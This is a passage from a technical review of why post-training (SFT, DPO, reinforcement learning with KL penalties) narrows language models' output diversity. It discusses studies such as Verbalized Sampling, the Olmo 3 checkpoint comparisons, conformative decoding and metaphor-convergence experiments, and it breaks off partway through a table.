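When both rewards and starting probabilities differ, the KL weight β determines which answer the trained model favors. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' simulations, an answer with a reward of 0.75 started out about seven times as likely as one with a reward of 1. The formula predicts that the two should be equally likely at β = 0.132. As predicted, the preference switched to the higher-reward answer between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. Both answers keep a substantial share of the probability only when β is near the value that makes them equally likely.

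*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to reach what looks like the opposite conclusion, that a KL penalty prevents collapse. The proof correctly shows that every answer with a nonzero starting probability keeps a nonzero probability, but an answer with a probability of one in 10⁴³ almost certainly won't appear even in fifty billion samples.

Reversing the penalty, from KL(p, p₀) to KL(p₀, p), helps preserve diversity but does not guarantee it. The reversed form penalizes a model heavily for abandoning answers that the starting model gives, but *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that the optimum still concentrates on one strategy once the reward gap is large enough relative to β. If the starting model gives two answers equally often, the better one reaches a 99% share when the gap is about 4.6 times β under the usual penalty and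 about 50 times β under the reversed one. For a gap of 0.1, this happens at a β of about 0.022 and 0.002, respectively.

Reward training with a KL penalty does not inherently narrow a model's output, because the optimum also depends on the reward. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives an example in which a suitable reward makes the optimum exactly match a target with two modes. GX-Chen and colleagues use the same idea in a practical method. Among the sampled answers whose reward passes a threshold, they choose the one with the highest starting probability p₀ as an anchor. Every other answer y that passes the threshold receives the anchor's reward plus a bonus of β log(p₀(anchor)/p₀(y)). The bonus is larger for answers with a lower starting probability, and it makes all the answers that pass the threshold equally likely at the optimum.

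They tested this by training a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, to pick 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward for either number. Across a range of KL weights and random seeds, all but one of the standard runs ended up producing only 1s or only 2s. With the corrected reward, many runs stayed close to an even split. Most of the collapsed standard runs settled on 1, which the starting model favoured. The optimum formula can explain those runs if the initial preference for 1 was very strong, but it can't explain a run that settled on 2, because with equal rewards the optimum never favours the initially less likely answer.

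### A preference for familiar text

When good answers receive equal rewards, the optimum leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that in practice the rewards are not equal, because raters prefer familiar text even when it is no better. The paper calls this typicality bias and cites psychological findings that people like things they have encountered before and judge text that is easy to process as truer and better.

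Zhang and colleagues use the log probability of a text under a base model as a measure of its familiarity. They write the reward as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α log p_base(y)

where r_true is the answer's real quality and α is the strength of the bias. (They also include a noise term that is the same for every answer to a prompt.) If reward training starts from that base model, substituting this reward into the optimum gives

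p\*(y) ∝ p_base(y)^γ × exp(r_true(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

For answers of equal quality, the last factor is the same and only the power matters. Whenever α is positive, γ is greater than 1, which shifts probability towards answers that were already common. Suppose that the base model compares time to a river, a thief and a candle with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and that α is twice β, so that γ is 3. Cubing these probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives 88.5%, 11.1% and 0.4%. The river was twice as likely as the thief and is now eight times as likely, although raters see no difference in quality. The effective number of metaphors falls from 2.5 to 1.5.

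The power applies to whole texts, so an idea's share depends partly on how many wordings it is split among. Suppose the thief's 30% belongs to a single stock sentence, while the river's 60% is split evenly among ten wordings. Cubing each text's probability then raises the thief's share to about 90%. The bias would therefore favour a familiar phrase over a familiar idea that people express in many ways.

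To measure the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness score, and measured how well base-model likelihood predicted the helpfulness score. They estimated α at 0.57 ± 0.07 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM 4.5. These data firmly support a positive α, but equally correct answers can still differ in quality. Clear writing is probably more helpful and more predictable, so part of α may reflect a reasonable preference for clarity.

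It is also hard to tell how much narrowing an α of this size would cause. Zhang and colleagues fitted α to log-likelihoods per token, but the optimum formula uses the log probability of the whole answer. Inserting 0.57 directly with β = 0.1 gives a power of 6.7. For answers of 100 tokens, however, a bias of 0.57 on the per-token average is only 0.0057 on the whole-answer total. The power is then about 1.06, which would move the 60/30/10 example only to about 61/29/9. Shorter answers would narrow more, with a power of about 1.6 at ten tokens. The scale of the rewards adds further uncertainty. The HelpSteer result is much better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

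### What Verbalized Sampling recovers

Zhang and colleagues reason that even a fully collapsed model, one that always returns its most likely response, can produce variety if the user asks for several answers at once. Such a model returns the same joke whenever someone asks for a joke, but if someone asks for five, its most likely response is a list of five jokes that normally differ from each other. In their method, Verbalized Sampling, the user asks for a set of answers with a probability for each. In one version, the user asks for answers from the tails of the distribution, each with a probability below 0.10.

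In creative writing, asking a model for several responses with their probabilities produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as a direct request, and recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity. Human evaluation scores rose by 25.7%. In another test, direct requests to name a US state returned California 95% of the time. When Claude 4 Sonnet instead gave several states with probabilities, those probabilities, averaged over ten trials, were close to how often each state appears in RedPajama, a public collection of training text.

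The benefit of asking for probabilities is less clear. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared Verbalized Sampling with a plain request for all the answers, using simple questions with many valid answers. With up to 100 answers, the plain request covered 92.4% with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 92.8% with GPT-4o, while the original Verbalized Sampling prompt covered 89.3% and 77.6%. Part of that gap comes from the original prompt's placement of the instructions in the system message. Adding probabilities to the plain request raised Llama's coverage to 93.8% but lowered GPT-4o's to 87.2%. Most of the benefit seems to come from asking for a list, which lets the model see its earlier answers and avoid repeating them.

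The recovered diversity shows that a finished model can still produce many of the alternatives it rarely gives when asked for one answer. A distribution sharpened by typicality bias would behave this way, and so would one sharpened by instruction tuning if the alternatives survived. The prompt's success is therefore weak evidence of which training stage reduced the diversity.

### Collapse between equally good answers

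The runs that had to choose between 1 and 2 suggest that the route training takes matters as well as its optimum. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse that route for the simplest objective, the average reward with no KL penalty. In their model, each possible outcome i has its own adjustable score z(i), and the softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities. Gradient ascent then changes each score at the rate

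dz(i)/dt = p(i) × (r(i) − r̄)

where r̄ is the average reward under the current probabilities. The factor p(i) appears because an outcome contributes to training only as often as the model samples it. For two outcomes with the same reward r, the logarithm of p(i)/p(j) therefore grows at the rate (p(i) − p(j)) × (r − r̄). The more common outcome gains on the other as long as their reward is above average.

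Suppose two correct answers start at 30% and 20%, a ratio of 1.5, and the remaining 50% is on wrong answers that earn nothing. Solving the equations shows that the ratio grows to about 4.8 by the time wrong answers fall to 1%, and to about 12.8 when they fall to 0.1%. An optimum with a KL penalty would keep the ratio at 1.5. The drift slows as wrong answers disappear, because r̄ approaches r. If there are no wrong answers to begin with, r̄ equals r and the ratio never changes.

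Sinha and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they call collapse inevitable even between outcomes with equal rewards. Their theorem also doesn't support their claim that collapse happens regardless of KL regularization, because it covers an objective without that term, and adding the term changes the optimum. The argument applies most directly to training like Olmo 3 Think's RLVR stage, which used no KL penalty. Even there it is idealized, because a language model has no separate score for each outcome and every update affects many answers at once.

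Their correction, inverse probability scaling, divides each reward by the current probability of the outcome. This cancels the advantage of common outcomes, so training settles where each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. Two equally good answers end up equally likely, and two answers with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9 end up at 52.6% and 47.4%. However, mediocre answers also remain likely in proportion to their rewards. If one excellent answer has a reward of 1 and a hundred mediocre ones have rewards of 0.1 each, the excellent answer ends up with a probability of only 9%.

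Sinha and colleagues added the correction to GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares their rewards. They estimated each outcome's probability from its frequency in the group. They tested the method with Gemma 3 4B on HypoSpace, a benchmark of problems with a known, finite set of valid solutions. The score is the share of those solutions that a model finds over many samples.

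| HypoSpace task | Standard GRPO | With inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| 3D structures | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Boolean expressions | 9.5% | 60.7% |

These improvements are large, but the standard runs included a KL penalty, so they don't test the theorem directly. In a separate demonstration on a grid, two endpoints earned the same reward, but 35 paths led to one and only 7 to the other. The model trained with standard GRPO reached both endpoints early in training, but later it almost always went to the one with more paths. With the correction, the model kept reaching both endpoints but still came to use only a few paths to each. The equivalent in text would be a model that keeps using several metaphors but words each one in much the same way every time.

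The method needs a program that can tell when two answers are the same outcome. This is easy for a causal graph, but with metaphors someone would first have to group the answers by idea, and the estimated probabilities would depend on the grouping. Sinha and colleagues don't test the method on open-ended writing, and they acknowledge that the estimates become noisy when there are many possible outcomes.

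### From the optimum to a trained model

Training seldom reaches the optimum. To make one answer 10⁴³ times as likely as another, an algorithm would have to keep lowering the probability of the less likely answer long after it had stopped sampling it, and real runs end after a fixed number of steps. GX-Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their theory is mainly about the endpoint, and one of their experiments suggests that a run can stop far from it. They trained the chat model Qwen3-1.7B with a reward model on real chat prompts, then sampled ten answers to each prompt in a creative test set. Before training, the ten answers contained an estimated 4.01 distinct ideas on average. After standard training with two different algorithms, they contained 3.96 and 3.88, differences well within the uncertainty of about 0.25. A collapse to a single answer would have brought the number close to 1. The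 corrected reward gave 4.14 or 4.62, depending on the direction of the KL penalty. Semantic diversity fell slightly after standard training, from 0.220 to about 0.19, and the corrected reward did not prevent this. Reinforcement learning has also preserved most of the starting model's diversity in some other runs.

A trained model can also be narrower than the optimum. For rewards of 0 and 1, the optimum is the starting distribution with the wrong answers removed, but the network may be unable to represent it. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts that a small β can then push training toward distributions that repeat a few safe answers, because those may be the only ones the network can represent with almost no errors. The prediction is qualitative, and the paper doesn't estimate how often real networks are in that position.

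The optimum formula also treats every prompt separately, so it makes no prediction for prompts outside the training set. Real networks carry what they learn from one prompt to another. When Dierking and colleagues trained models toward one side of disagreements about cultural values, the shift spread to new topics and to free-form answers, although all the training questions were multiple choice. Rewarding a model for mathematics could likewise change the metaphors it writes.

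The objective also doesn't predict where in the network a change will occur, because it depends only on the output, as a comparison of texts does. If each metaphor in the 60/30/10 example is a single token, tripling every score in the output head would change the probabilities to 88.5%, 11.1% and 0.4% and leave all the hidden states unchanged. Changes in the early layers that weakened the thief and candle metaphors before the output head could produce the same probabilities.

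## Comparisons of models before and after each training stage

The most direct way to find out which training stage narrows a model's output is to compare answers sampled before and after each stage. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) made an early comparison of this kind in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. As Karouzos and colleagues summarize it, RLHF reduced diversity both among answers to the same prompt and across answers to different prompts. Later researchers attributed the loss to different stages: for creative tasks, O'Mahony and colleagues (2024) pointed to the reward step; for reasoning tasks, Dang and colleagues (2025) pointed to SFT; and for story writing, Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025) pointed to DPO in *Mind the Gap*.

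These conclusions needn't conflict, because each training stage combines a method with a dataset, and either could cause diversity to fall between two checkpoints.

### Three routes from one base model

Karouzos and colleagues tried to separate the effects of training method and training data using 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, all descended from one base model. The Think and Instruct lines both go through SFT, DPO and RLVR, but with different data. Six RL-Zero models go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. Each checkpoint wrote 16 answers per prompt in 15 tasks, including mathematics, coding, summaries, stories and questions about contested values. The researchers removed any written reasoning before scoring the answers.

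The table shows how much semantic diversity each stage removed or restored, expressed as a percentage of the base model's diversity and averaged over the tasks.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the different patterns of diversity loss in Think and Instruct to the training data. Two language models wrote the answers in Think's SFT data, while Instruct's came from a wider range of sources, including three GPT models. They also suggest that DPO removed little diversity in the Think line because little was left to remove. But DPO also removed a smaller share of the remaining diversity in Think (about 11%) than in Instruct (about 37%), so this can only be part of the explanation. The DPO data also differed,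 with the Instruct set adding multi-turn conversations and pairs judged by a GPT model.

A more serious confound is that the Instruct line's SFT stage started from the Think checkpoint that had just finished SFT, not from the base model. Along this path, average diversity was 38% of the base level after Think's SFT, 62% after Instruct's SFT, 39% after DPO and 34% after reinforcement learning. The second round of instruction tuning therefore increased diversity, on average and on 13 of the 15 tasks. Instruction tuning can evidently widen a model's output as well as narrow it. How much diversity the Instruct data would have removed from the base model is unknown, because nobody trained the base model on that data alone.

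The averages also hide large differences between tasks.

| Task | Think: SFT | Think: DPO | Instruct: SFT | Instruct: DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories (WritingPrompts) | −56 | −6 | −49 | −9 |
| Contested values (PRISM) | −75 | −3 | −65 | −11 |
| General instructions (Alpaca) | −56 | −7 | −47 | −15 |
| News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | −70 | −8 | −20 | −53 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | −66 | −13 | −8 | −48 |

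In the Instruct line, DPO removed more diversity than SFT on only six tasks, which involved summaries, mathematics, predicting what code does, and common misconceptions. On the open-ended tasks, which matter most for homogeneity, most of the eventual loss had occurred by the end of SFT in both lines. The second round of instruction tuning recovered only about 12% of the earlier loss on stories and about 13% on contested values, compared with 89% on TruthfulQA.

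The RL-Zero result is weak evidence that reinforcement learning hardly narrows a model, because most of the RL-Zero models changed little in other ways too. Their accuracy on a single attempt at GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was between 50% and 61%, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the finished Think model. A language model judging their stories against the base model's chose each about half the time, so the training probably changed the stories too little to make them much less varied.

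One coding variant is a better test because training raised its score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from 1.6% to 66.5%. Its semantic diversity on those problems was 0.44, slightly above the base model's 0.41. Its correct programs were less diverse than the base model's (0.07 against 0.12), but the base model solved so few problems that this comparison is weak.

### Why wording stays varied

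On most tasks, lexical diversity held steady or rose during post-training while semantic diversity fell. Karouzos and colleagues measure lexical diversity by counting the different n-grams in all 16 answers and dividing by the number expected if the model drew words at random. This corrects for length, but 16 stories with the same plot can still score well if each uses a rich vocabulary. Instruction tuning on fluent answers from a few sources presumably encourages this combination, because the model can learn both a large vocabulary and a narrow range of ideas from them.

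The base model's repetition also exaggerates the rise in lexical diversity. Raising its temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 increased its lexical score on stories from 0.23 to 0.36, but its semantic diversity only from 0.54 to 0.59. The finished Think model's lexical score is still far higher, at 0.80. On XSum, where models write one-sentence news summaries, lexical diversity instead fell from 0.67 to 0.59 in Think and 0.48 in Instruct.

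A third measure, which uses a classifier to judge whether pairs of answers contradict each other, suggests much less narrowing. A score of 1 means that, on balance, two texts neither imply nor contradict each other, and higher scores mean more contradiction. The base model scored 1.16 on stories, Think 1.12 and Instruct 1.02. Karouzos and colleagues take this as a sign that the finished models still write logically distinct stories. But the measure compares sentences in matching positions, so two stories with the same plot could score as distinct just because a character has a different name or job.

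### Wrong answers and correct ones

Some loss of diversity is welcome. If a base model makes ten different mistakes on a mathematics problem and a trained model makes none, the trained model's answers will be more alike. To separate this from narrowing among good answers, Karouzos and colleagues computed semantic diversity once over all 16 answers, D(all), and once over the correct answers only, D(correct), for prompts with at least two correct answers. The share of the loss that remains among correct answers is

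[D(correct, base) − D(correct, trained)] / [D(all, base) − D(all, trained)]

The reported share is 83.4% on IFEval, where a program checks whether an answer follows instructions about its format. It is so high because removing errors explains very little of the lost diversity. On average for the Think line, diversity fell almost as much among correct answers (from 0.333 to 0.187) as among all answers (from 0.349 to 0.196).

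On MBPP, a set of short Python problems, the researchers report a share of only 38%, but their average scores give a higher one. In the Think line, diversity fell from 0.291 to 0.089 among all programs and from 0.196 to 0.064 among correct ones. The second drop is 65% of the first, and the same calculation gives 62% for Instruct. The reported 38% may be the share due to removing errors, or the researchers may have averaged over problems differently. By either calculation, removing errors explains more of the loss on MBPP than on IFEval.

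The correct-only scores also cover different problems for different models. The base model solved 24% of MBPP problems on a single attempt, so its score mostly reflects easier problems, while the finished Think model's score includes harder ones. If easy problems have fewer distinct solutions, the calculation understates how much the correct answers narrowed.

The split doesn't apply to stories, because they have no correct answer. IFEval is the closest substitute, since texts with very different content can satisfy the same formatting rule. The IFEval results suggest that most of the narrowing in open-ended writing affects acceptable answers too. But incoherent text can pass a format check, so some of the base model's diversity on IFEval may be of little use.

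### Answers without written reasoning

Karouzos and colleagues tested whether the Think models lose diversity by settling on one idea while writing out their reasoning. They inserted an empty reasoning block, which makes the model answer at once. They report that this did not restore diversity and conclude that the collapse is in the model's weights.

The scores for open-ended writing mostly support the claim that turning off reasoning restores little diversity. Without reasoning, the finished Think model's diversity rose from 0.199 to 0.245 on stories, about 13% of the way back to the base model's 0.540, and from 0.091 to only 0.102 on contested values. The scores for summaries contradict the claim. Diversity doubled from 0.161 to 0.323 on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts to summarize, which is close to the base model's 0.353. On CNN/DailyMail it rose from 0.091 to 0.220. But the summaries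 also got much worse. A judge model preferred Think's TL;DR summaries to the reference summaries 38% of the time with reasoning and 12.5% without it, so much of the added variety may come from poor summaries.

The test is good evidence that written reasoning isn't the main immediate cause of the narrowing in stories. Training on reasoning examples could still be a cause, since it also changed how the model answers without writing out its reasoning. The test also doesn't show where in the network the change took place, because training can alter weights in any layer.

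In one comparison from the same test, narrowing reduced the benefit of sampling several answers to each problem. On algebra problems, the Think model without reasoning and the RL-Zero model trained on mathematics both answered about 49% correctly, but the RL-Zero model's correct answers were about twice as diverse. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the RL-Zero model's accuracy by 15 percentage points, compared with 7 for the Think model.

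### Temperature and length

Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. They tested a temperature of 1.0 only on the base model, and its average semantic diversity was 11% lower at 0.6 than at 1.0. From this they conclude that temperature can't explain losses as large as 62%.

The check does not show how much a low temperature affects the trained models, and the effect could be larger for them than for the base model. In the earlier example of three words that can follow "Time is a", probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 still amount to about 2.9 effective words at a temperature of 0.6. At the same temperature, probabilities of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03 drop from 1.5 effective words to 1.1, and a top-p of 0.95 then leaves only "river". A low temperature can therefore widen the measured gap between a base model and a more concentrated trained one. It is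 unlikely to create the whole gap, but the stage percentages might be smaller at a temperature of 1.

Answer length is another possible confound, since embeddings tend to place longer texts closer together. Karouzos and colleagues found that tasks with longer answers did not have systematically lower diversity. But they averaged over all 13 models within each task, so this finding doesn't test whether a training stage that lengthens answers also lowers their diversity scores.

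### The drop at DPO in story writing

Peeperkorn and colleagues used stories from the same dataset, WritingPrompts, but found the steepest drop in diversity at DPO. They selected 53 prompts, each with at least 50 human stories written before chatbots were common. For each prompt, a model wrote 50 stories of up to 500 tokens at temperature 1 and top-p 0.95. Each story continued the first 20 tokens of a different human story, because base models often produced repetitive text or no story without such an opening.

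The first comparison was between base and finished versions of five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Gemma 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral, OLMo and OLMo 2. In all five cases, the finished version wrote less diverse stories for the same prompt than the base version did, by both lexical and semantic measures. Part of the loss depends on the prompt format, since the finished models' stories were generally less diverse when the prompt was a chat message than when it was text to continue.

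The researchers compared the training stages of OLMo and OLMo 2. Diversity within each prompt fell after both SFT and DPO, while RLVR had little effect. DPO had a much stronger effect than SFT on two other measures, recall and Mauve, computed across all prompts together. Recall is the share of human stories that lie within the region of embedding space covered by the model's stories. Mauve compares the overall distributions of human and model text, and its score can fall because of lower quality as well as lower diversity.

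Several differences between the studies could explain why one places the main loss at SFT and the other at DPO:

- **Measure.** Karouzos and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt. Recall compares model stories with human ones across prompts, so it can fall if a model's stories move away from human writing without becoming more alike.
- **Prompts.** The human openings kept Peeperkorn and colleagues' base models on task. Karouzos and colleagues gave every sample the same prompt, so some of their base model's diversity may have come from failed stories, which SFT would remove. The 50 different openings also add variety at every stage and could hide some of the narrowing at SFT.
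- **Data.** OLMo and OLMo 2 came out in 2024, before DeepSeek-R1, one of the two models that wrote Think's SFT answers. If their SFT data left more diversity intact, DPO had more to remove, as in the Instruct line.
- **Temperature.** The two studies used 1 and 0.6, which could change the relative size of the stages.

The choice of measure probably matters a great deal, because the within-prompt scores in both studies fell at both SFT and DPO. Nobody has yet tested both sets of checkpoints with the same prompts, settings and measures, so it is unclear how much each difference between the studies contributes.

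### Mixing the base model back in

Peeperkorn and colleagues also tried to restore diversity without retraining. Their method, conformative decoding, runs the finished model and its base model side by side. At each token, the finished model determines which tokens are allowed under top-p, and the program then scores each allowed token as

γ log p(finished) + (1 − γ) log p(base)

It turns the scores back into probabilities and samples from them. Suppose the finished model gives "river", "thief" and "teacher" probabilities of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03, and the base model gives them 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. A top-p of 0.95 removes "teacher", which leaves "river" with 93% and "thief" with 7%. With γ at 0.5, the mixture gives "river" 79% and "thief" 21%. The base model can't bring "teacher" back, and it would have no effect at all if the finished model gave "river" 95% or more. (Peeperkorn and colleagues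 write that a higher γ would increase diversity, but in their formula it gives the finished model more weight, which should usually do the opposite.)

At γ = 0.5, diversity among stories for the same prompt rose in every model except Llama 3.1, which had lost the least diversity of the five in post-training. Recall and Mauve rose for all five, and the stories remained about as realistic by the researchers' measure. The gains were modest, as one would expect if many alternatives are already missing from the finished model, but they show that some remain among its likelier tokens. The method requires running two models.

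### A study that found no significant change

In *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, Mahapatra (2026) argues that post-training does not cause the recognizable style of model text. He counted 24 features, including headings, bullet points, semicolons and the phrase "delve into", in answers to 15 requests for essays on subjects such as remote work and climate change. He then divided each feature's frequency in model text by its frequency in a large collection of human writing. The table gives the average ratio over all features for four base models and their instruction-tuned versions.

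| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 8.1 | 104.6 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.0 | 10.9 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4 | 10.6 | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.9 | 7.0 | 0.46 |

The average ratio more than doubled in three of the four pairs, but Mahapatra concludes from the high p-values that alignment training does not make the divergence worse. Headings alone account for about five sixths of the instruction-tuned OLMo model's average, because they were extremely rare in the human text used for comparison. With only 24 features and such large differences between them, a test can easily miss a doubling of the average, so the data are compatible with both no effect and a large one.

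The results suggest that some of this style predates instruction tuning. The base version of Llama 3.1 used "delve into" about 178 times as often as the human text. However, the comparison is uneven because the models were writing essays, while the human text covers every kind of document. Mahapatra lists this mismatch as one of the two main causes of the divergence.

The study measured how often features appear. Such frequencies are averages, like Li and colleagues' share of emotional sentences, and don't measure output diversity, so the study doesn't contradict the losses of semantic diversity that the other researchers measured. It is mainly relevant to claims that post-training created the whole "AI style".

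Mahapatra also trained four small models from scratch, three of them with a bonus for high next-token entropy. The strongest bonus raised the share of distinct four-word sequences from 0.28 to 0.80. It also raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, from 48 to 787. He considers this increase acceptable for the sake of diversity. A simpler reading is that the model became much worse at predicting language, so its output moved closer to random text, which contains few repeated phrases.

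### Diversity among good answers

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, argue that diversity has little practical value unless the answers are good enough to use. They define effective semantic diversity as diversity among outputs that meet a quality threshold. On tasks that need no human judge, preference-tuned models were often less diverse than other models when quality was ignored, but they had higher effective semantic diversity than base models and models with only supervised fine-tuning.

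This seems to conflict with Karouzos and colleagues' finding that post-training also narrows correct answers, but the HumanEval results show how both can be true. Even with 16 attempts per problem, the base model solved only 14% of the problems, while the finished Think model solved 96%, so on most problems only Think produced any working programs. Counting distinct working programs would therefore favour Think, even if two correct programs from the base model typically differ more than two from Think. The count measures how much useful variety a user can expect from a batch, while researchers can compare correct answers with one another to see whether training removed good alternatives.

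In story writing, the trade-off between quality and variety depends on the quality threshold. In Karouzos and colleagues' tests, a judge model preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's in about 97% of comparisons. If most base-model stories are unreadable, their variety is worth little, and a strict threshold would favour the finished models. But a judge that prefers polished, conventional stories could also reject unusual stories that a writer wants.

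In some tasks, varied answers are part of doing well. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, found that base models consistently did better than their aligned versions at random number generation, rock-paper-scissors, hide-and-seek and creative writing. Aligned models favoured 7 when generating random numbers, and their moves were almost completely predictable in some game situations. These failures are easier to interpret than a narrow set of stories, because a uniform random choice has a known correct distribution and a predictable player is easy to beat. In creative writing, West and Potts found that aligned models favoured pleasantness over originality. Models that did better on common benchmarks tended to do worse on these tasks, so poor training alone doesn't explain the loss.

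## Experiments that change the training data or the prompt

Comparing checkpoints shows how much diversity disappears during a training stage, but each stage adds thousands or millions of examples at once. Some researchers have made much smaller changes, such as adding one example to the training data or a few words to the prompt. Most of them want to know whether post-training creates the narrowing or brings out preferences that the base model already has. If the preferences come from the base model, more varied instruction data may help little.

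Fortier and colleagues argue that instruction tuning can reveal or amplify convergence on a favourite answer, but can't introduce it.

### Similarity after instruction tuning

The experiments began with checkpoints of Olmo 3 and of Tulu 3, a family of open assistants built on Llama 3.1 base models. Each checkpoint generated 50 answers to each of the 100 open-ended questions from Jiang and colleagues. The table shows the average similarity scores, converted to semantic diversity.

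| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.210 | 0.178 | 0.169 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.188 | 0.163 | 0.163 |
| Tulu 3.1 8B | 0.294 | 0.198 | 0.193 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 0.268 | 0.181 | 0.185 |

Fortier and colleagues conclude that convergence is already strong after SFT and that the later stages add only modestly to it. This fits Olmo 3, where DPO removed about 14% of the diversity left after SFT, but it fits the two Tulu models less well, where DPO removed about a third. The smaller Tulu model's answers after SFT were also no more alike, on average, than the pairs of answers with different ideas that Schaeffer and colleagues used as a stricter null. This comparison is rough because the questions differ.

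The ranking of questions by how uniform their answers were hardly changed between stages, with rank correlations from 0.87 to 0.99. Questions that drew uniform answers after SFT still did at the end. But the ranking would probably be stable whatever caused the uniformity, because some questions restrict the answer more than others. For example, almost any writer asked for a sentence that ends in "apple" will produce a similar one.

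The table has no row for the base models because they don't reliably answer questions, so it can't show whether SFT created the similarity or whether it was already present in the base models.

### Teaching only the format

To separate the two, Fortier and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model themselves. They used 950 examples from LIMA, a small set of curated instructions and answers that contains no requests for metaphors, and added 30 metaphors in the form "[topic] is a [vehicle]". The vehicle is the image the topic is compared to, such as the river in "time is a river". None of the 30 metaphors used the five test topics (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) or the vehicles they were studying. They then sampled 100 metaphors on each test topic.

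The trained model clearly favoured one metaphor for each of four topics: a river for time, a photograph for nostalgia, a shadow for doubt and a map for language. Its metaphors for the fifth topic, hope, were more varied. The strength of the preference varied widely by topic. In a repeat that updated all the model's weights instead of small add-on matrices, the river's share was 57% and the photograph's 79%, but the shadow's was only 20%. With a second format, "Like [vehicle], [topic] is", the favourites were similar but somewhat less dominant.

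No training example mentioned a river, so the preference for it must have come from somewhere else, and the base model is the obvious source. But Claude, Anthropic's assistant, wrote the 30 metaphors in the training data, after several rounds of prompting for creative and non-generic ones. Even examples about other topics can teach a tone as well as a format, and a tone may go with some images more than others. It is hard to say how much this matters without also training on 30 metaphors by human writers.

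### Adding one metaphor per topic

The next experiment added one metaphor for each of the five topics, under the same instruction that the test would use. In separate runs, the added metaphors used the vehicle that had been most common after format training, the second most common, the sixth most common, or a food that had never appeared. One food metaphor compared time to a sandwich made in the morning and eaten at noon.

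The most common vehicles rose to between 48% and 92% of the answers. The sixth most common reached only 1% to 12%, and the model did not learn the foods at all. Fortier and colleagues conclude that the model can't learn a vehicle under these conditions unless its distribution already contains it.

This pattern could arise without a special barrier against new ideas if one added example multiplies the odds of its vehicle by the same factor, whatever the vehicle's starting share. With a factor of five, a vehicle that starts at 40% rises to 77%, one that starts at 2% rises to 9%, and one that starts at one in 10,000 rises to about one in 2,000, which would almost certainly not show up in 100 samples. A factor of five is plausible, since in the runs that updated all the weights, the example multiplied the river's odds by about seven and those of the map, the shadow and the seed (the favourite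 for hope in those runs) by about three, though the photograph's share fell slightly.

On this account, enough repetition should implant any vehicle. The sandwich metaphor did take hold when the researchers included five to seven copies of it. (If each copy multiplied the odds by five, six copies would take a vehicle from one in 10,000 to about 61%.) Seven copies are still less than 1% of the training set. So the claim that SFT can't introduce convergence holds for a single example but not for a handful.

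It is disputed which of these is closer to real post-training. Fortier and colleagues consider even one copy a strong test, because models converge on many answers that appear nowhere in their instruction data. But commercial and open instruction sets can contain millions of examples, often written by a few language models. If those models tend to use the same image for time, the data may repeat it far more than seven times.

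The sixth most common vehicle for time, a thief, also fits the theory poorly. It is among the most familiar metaphors for time in English, yet one example did little to make it more common in the model's answers. A vehicle's share of the format-trained model's answers seems to predict the effect of an example, and this share isn't a simple measure of how strongly the base model associates the image with time. A preliminary analysis by the researchers also found that a metaphor's frequency in the pretraining text doesn't by itself predict whether a model converges on it.

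The food examples had a side effect that matters more for remedies. No food appeared in the answers, but in the runs that updated all the weights, one odd example per topic made the favourite metaphor less common on every topic. The photograph's share fell from 79% to 32% and the river's from 57% to 39%. These figures suggest that diversifying instruction data could help, although Fortier and colleagues suggest it might not directly solve the problem. Each figure comes from a single training run and 100 samples, so the experiment would be worth repeating with more topics.

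### Prompting base models for metaphors

If the favourites come from the base model, the right prompt should bring them out without further training. Fortier and colleagues tried three prompts on the base versions of Llama 3.1, Olmo 3 and Qwen3, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The plainest was "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", for the model to continue. The second put three well-known metaphors, including love as a battlefield, before the plain prompt. The third put an assistant's greeting, "Sure! Happy to help.", before it.

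With the plain prompt, the metaphors were varied and untidy. One answer defined nostalgia as "a form of schizophrenia". The greeting made the metaphors much more uniform. The table compares the most common vehicle after the greeting with the vehicles the Llama model used most after format training.

| Topic | Llama 3.1, format-trained | Llama 3.1 base | Olmo 3 base | Qwen3 base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
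| Time | river | river (87%) | thief (85%) | thief (76%) |
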